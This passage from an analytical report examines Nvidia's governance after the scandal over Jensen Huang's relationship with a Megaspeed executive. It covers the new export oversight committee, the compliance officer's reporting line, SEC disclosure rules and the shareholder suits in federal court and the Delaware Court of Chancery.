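The board would also keep all its powers. It could dismiss Huang or cut his pay for breaking company rules, whether or not he had committed a crime. A pardon might help Kim, since Huang would have less to lose by handing over his personal phone. But it might discourage employees from speaking frankly about a chief executive whom the president had protected twice.

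## New controls, disclosure and shareholders' remedies

Nvidia's directors began changing the company's export oversight before Joon H. Kim had reported anything. On 17 November, while Jensen Huang was out of office, Nvidia announced a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee of three independent directors. On 23 November, the day he returned, Nvidia said that the committee was hiring lawyers with national-security experience, who would bring in expert advisers, and that the company would look for its first chief compliance officer.

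### The export committee

Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs the new committee. The other two members, Stephen Neal and John Dabiri, also sit on the board's governance committee, which Neal chairs and which oversaw trade compliance until the new committee took over responsibility for exports. Neal is the stranger choice because he is a likely witness in Kim's inquiry.

Nora Johnson, who joined the board only in July, is easier to defend. According to Nvidia's announcement of her appointment, she has a law degree and chairs the audit committee of the drug company Pfizer, so she should be used to a heavily regulated business.

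The committee will meet at least quarterly, with some sessions held without managers. This is a modest promise, since the governance committee already met three times last year. The new reporting lines are more important, because Nvidia's national security and trade compliance teams now report directly to the committee. An employee with doubts about a customer can therefore tell directors without going through the chief executive.

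The teams also answer to the chief executive on day-to-day operations. *Nvidia’s interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance* (Estrada, 2026) described this supervision as part of Kress's interim job. Huang is chief executive again, so an export specialist who wants to block a sale presumably still answers to him day to day.

### The chief compliance officer

Nvidia announced on 23 November that the compliance officer would report to the governance committee. A week later, Bonifacic (2026), in *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*, wrote that the officer would instead report to Huang. The next day, Outlook India's *Nvidia Appoints Board-Level Chief Compliance Officer Amid US Export Control Scrutiny* (2026) still said the officer would report to the board. Both accounts could be partly right, because many compliance officers work for the chief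 executive but also have a separate line to the directors. Nvidia should clarify the reporting line, since it created the post while investigating the chief executive's compliance with company rules.

Nvidia does not seem to have appointed its first chief compliance officer yet, although Outlook India's headline suggests otherwise. It has reportedly given the search to the recruitment firm Russell Reynolds Associates (Tilo, 2026, *Nvidia begins search for first chief compliance officer*).

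The compliance officer will have real power if the directors alone can dismiss them or cut their pay and budget. The right to stop a sale matters just as much. Teter testified that Huang accepted the block on Megaspeed, but a strong compliance officer would not need the chief executive's agreement. Nvidia's order system could hold a suspicious shipment until the officer released it. Only the export committee could overrule the officer, and it would have to give written reasons.

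Outsiders could check this if Nvidia published the number of orders its compliance staff held or refused each year, without naming the customers. Zero would be hard to believe from a company that sells more than $100 billion of products a quarter.

The new structure may also leave a gap, because export staff report to one committee while the compliance officer was supposed to report to another. Neal and Dabiri sit on both, which helps, but Nvidia needs to settle who decides cases in which an export problem also breaches the code of conduct.

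### What Nvidia has to disclose

Securities law requires companies to report specific information at specific times, not everything investors would like to know. The Supreme Court wrote in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that "silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading". In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), it held that investors can sue over an omission under the main anti-fraud rule only if the omission makes something the company said misleading.

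No general SEC rule requires a company to publish an internal investigation, so Kim's report can stay private. Nvidia might still have to disclose individual findings that affected its accounts or legal risks.

Nvidia had four business days to report Huang's resignation on a Form 8-K. YAC News noted that the filing disclosed no severance and did not mention the investigation. Huang probably received no severance, because Nvidia would have had to report a material severance agreement. The company must also report important pay arrangements that it makes or changes when it appoints a chief executive, so it should have disclosed a pay cut if the directors had made one a condition of his return.

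SEC rules require a company to disclose when it excuses its chief executive from an important part of its code of ethics. If the company learns of a serious breach and doesn't act within a reasonable time, the SEC treats that as an implicit waiver. The rule covers conflicts between personal and professional relationships. Huang has admitted breaking Nvidia's code, but the directors can answer that they accepted his resignation and are still investigating. If the investigation ends without any penalty, that answer will be much weaker, and Nvidia might have to disclose an implicit waiver.

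The rules on related persons are narrow. A company must disclose dealings worth more than $120,000 in which a director, an executive or a close relative has a material interest, which is why shareholders could learn what Nvidia paid a director's son. The rules don't cover a romantic partner who lives outside the executive's household. Even if such a relationship influenced billions of dollars of sales to Megaspeed, Nvidia would not have had to list the sales under these rules unless Jensen Huang had a material interest in them himself. Nvidia's own code was supposed to cover such conflicts, but it relied on Huang to report any such relationship.

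### The late quarterly report

On 4 December, Nvidia notified the SEC that its quarterly report would be late. It had not missed such a deadline since September 2006, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). Three days earlier, Kress had told a conference that the company was "well into completing" the report. The rules give Nvidia five extra days, until 9 December.

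The company blamed "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting. This means there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would fail to prevent or catch an important error in the accounts, not that the accounts contain one. But investors can no longer rely on the earlier audit of those controls by PwC, Nvidia's auditor, according to *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026).

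The notice also gave the fullest account so far of what Kim is investigating. Dina reported that his inquiry covers:

- whether Jensen Huang's relationship with the former Megaspeed executive broke US law or company policy;
- his relationships with Nvidia employees;
- the relationship between Ajay Puri, Nvidia's former head of worldwide field operations, and a former sales leader at the server maker Supermicro;
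- possible breaches of export controls.

This scope is much better than the board's original announcement suggested. Puri's inclusion is a good sign because it suggests the investigators are following evidence beyond the chief executive, though it does not show that Puri did anything illegal. It is less clear whether Kim may examine the directors' own oversight.

The chief executive and the finance chief must each certify that a quarterly report is not misleading and that they have told the auditors about any fraud involving management. A knowingly false certification is a crime. Huang will have to certify the late report while Kim is still checking whether Huang broke the law.

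### Huang's pay

Nvidia has not announced a cut in Huang's pay or any recovery of past pay. He received $36 million for the year to January 2026, according to a shareholder's complaint described in Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Derivative Suit Names Jensen Huang, Others* (2026).

Two federal rules allow or require the recovery of executive pay, but only if the company corrects its past accounts; a material weakness alone is not enough. Stock-exchange rules then require the company to take back any bonus that the wrong figures inflated, even from an executive who did nothing wrong. If misconduct caused the error, the SEC can also recover bonuses and profits on share sales from the chief executive and finance chief.

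The directors could still withhold a bonus or future share awards for breaking the code. Shareholders can check next year's proxy statement for any awards that Huang lost when he resigned and got back when he returned. They also vote regularly on executive pay, but the result is only advisory.

### The lawsuits so far

Investors have sued in two courts. At least four suits were pending in San Francisco federal court in early December, according to The Straits Times' *Lawyers suing Nvidia seize ‘gold mine’ in Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). The suits are securities class actions, in which investors seek compensation for their own losses, and derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues directors or managers on the company's behalf and any money goes to the company.

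| Plaintiff (2026) | Court | Main claim | Who would receive the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Kistenmacher, 9 November | Federal court, Northern District of California | Nvidia and Jensen Huang misled investors about Alice Huang and Megaspeed | Investors |
| Steve Schnipper, 18 November | Federal court, Northern District of California | Directors and executives allowed misleading filings and breached their duties | Nvidia |
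| Rob Jennis, 4 December | Delaware Court of Chancery | Directors breached their duties by reinstating Jensen Huang, who had concealed the relationship | Nvidia |

In November, Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair* also described a California suit, possibly Schnipper's, that accuses directors and executives of making $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring red flags. All of these claims are unproven.

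### Suing over misleading statements

Kistenmacher wants to represent people who bought shares between 9 October and 8 November, according to *Nvidia and Jensen Huang face shareholder lawsuit alleging investors were misled* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The article links the first date to the New York Times's report of the affair, but the Times did not report the relationship until 29 October 2026. The period more likely begins on 9 October 2025, when the Times wrote about Megaspeed. Schnipper's complaint, which draws on Kistenmacher's case, uses that date.

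In the 2025 article, Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo said that Megaspeed's owner was headquartered outside China and had "no China shareholders", and that Nvidia had "found no evidence of diversion". According to Bot Mutiny, Schnipper contrasts this with a Commerce Department official who visited a Megaspeed data centre in 2024 and found it "suspicious". The official's suspicion does not make Rizzo's statement false, and an internal document showing that Nvidia's own staff had doubts would help the plaintiffs more.

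To win, investors must show that a false or misleading statement was important, that whoever was responsible knew it was false or was reckless about it, and that the statement caused their losses. Their complaint must already contain facts that make fraudulent intent at least as plausible as any innocent explanation, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Tellabs* (2007).

The Straits Times wrote that plaintiffs will have to prove Jensen Huang knew Alice Huang was an intelligence asset. That seems right for a claim that he hid a known spy, but too strict for claims about Megaspeed, which could succeed even if she never worked for China. The Megaspeed claims look more promising because Jensen Huang told the House that he was personally aware of evidence of chip diversion by early 2026. The federal appeals court that covers California has ruled that a company can mislead investors by describing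 a risk as merely possible when it has already happened. If Nvidia's later filings described diversion as merely possible, what he told the House could be very damaging.

In 2023 the same court revived an investor suit against Nvidia over what Huang knew about sales to cryptocurrency miners, partly because former employees had described sales data available to him. The Supreme Court took Nvidia's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the case. But in 2017 the appeals court ruled that Hewlett-Packard had not misled investors by promoting a code of ethics that its chief executive, Mark Hurd, then broke. Investors will therefore struggle to win if they argue only that Huang broke Nvidia's code.

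Losses may be the hardest part of the plaintiffs' case. The shares fell $7.97 on 9 November, from about $186.64, and by 7 December they were trading around $130, roughly $57 lower. The plaintiffs will want to count most of that fall, but some of it reflected Huang's resignation. Michael Klausner of Stanford Law School told The Straits Times that this could be a serious problem for them. Nvidia can point to the 31% rise on the day Huang returned as evidence that investors had been more worried about losing him than about what he had done.

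Reed Kathrein of the law firm Hagens Berman thinks the case could produce one of the largest securities fraud settlements ever. The record is about $7.2 billion, in the Enron case. His firm is looking for clients, so his estimate is partly an advertisement. The court will first choose a lead plaintiff, probably a large fund, whose lawyers will write a more detailed complaint.

### The duty of oversight

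Nvidia is incorporated in Delaware (The Straits Times, *Nvidia board sued by investor for rehiring Jensen Huang after affairs*, 2026). The state's Supreme Court set out the test for directors' duty of oversight in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), building on a 1996 case about the health-care company Caremark. Shareholders must prove either that the directors utterly failed to set up a system for reporting and controlling risks, or that they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it.

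In both cases the directors must have acted in bad faith, which means they knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough. The judge in the Caremark case called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Directors can usually point to a committee, minutes and reports, and shareholders rarely have evidence of what the directors were thinking.

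Some suits do get past the first stage, including two over boards' neglect of a risk central to the business. In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, to proceed because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Boeing's directors settled a similar case over two fatal crashes for $237.5 million.

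Export controls are arguably just as important to Nvidia, but its governance committee discussed trade compliance, so it is hard to argue that the directors had no system for overseeing it. Shareholders would have to show that the directors ignored warnings, such as the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed, its request for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 or the New York Times article that October.

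A warning counts against the directors only if it reached them. No public evidence shows that anyone told them about the investigation or the request for records while Nvidia was still selling to Megaspeed. If someone did, the directors could reply that the company stopped selling a month after the request. They can't claim to have missed the newspaper article, which appeared after the sales had ended but should still have prompted them to ask Jensen Huang how well he knew Alice Huang. "If they never asked him, that is the Caremark problem," Tian and Jeffrey Sonnenfeld write. Failing to ask would certainly be poor oversight, but a court would probably want more evidence of bad faith than that.

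Nvidia's admission that hotline reports about a former executive did not reach the right people could help shareholders by showing that the system failed. It could also help the directors, because it suggests that managers did not inform them. A 2023 ruling in the McDonald's litigation extended the duty of oversight to senior managers, so some of them may be easier to sue than the board.

### The suit over Huang's return

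Jennis is challenging a decision the directors made, rather than a risk they ignored. His lawyers argue that the directors knew President Trump's endorsement was "no substitute for their own investigation". The criticism is strong, but Delaware's courts rarely overturn an informed business decision made in good faith. The board can say that it met Huang several times, consulted the government and saw the company losing enormous value without him.

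Jennis must also show why he, rather than the board, should control a claim that belongs to Nvidia. Under a 2021 Delaware ruling, he needs to raise serious doubt about whether at least half of the directors could judge the claim fairly. The board has 11 members, so he needs six. Huang is one, and the four directors who joined in the 1990s are the obvious next candidates. He would still need one more, perhaps Neal or Aarti Shah, whose son works at Nvidia. But Delaware's courts usually require more than friendship or long service, so Jennis could easily fail to reach six.

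The amount at stake is also uncertain. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia investor sues board for damage caused by rehiring Huang* reports that the suit links possible damages to a $290 billion share repurchase plan. Jennis argues that Huang's secrecy had inflated the share price. Nvidia could have overpaid only for shares it bought, and only by whatever part of the price was inflated. Nvidia (2026) reported in its annual review that it returned $41 billion to shareholders in the year to January 2026.

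### Inspecting the company's records

Delaware law lets shareholders inspect certain company records for evidence before they sue. They need a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing, and a credible basis for suspecting it, but they do not have to prove it occurred. In a 2022 case about Nvidia's cryptocurrency-related sales, the Delaware Supreme Court agreed that shareholders had met this standard, although it sent part of the dispute back to the lower court.

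A 2025 change in the law limited shareholders mostly to inspecting formal documents, such as board and committee minutes, the papers directors received and directors' questionnaires about their independence. Emails and text messages are much harder to get. Even so, the minutes should show when the governance committee first discussed Megaspeed and what the directors considered before they voted to bring Huang back.

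If Nvidia refuses a request or does not answer within five business days, the shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection. Such cases often take months. An investor who wants the minutes before the 26 March deadline for nominating new directors would need to ask soon.
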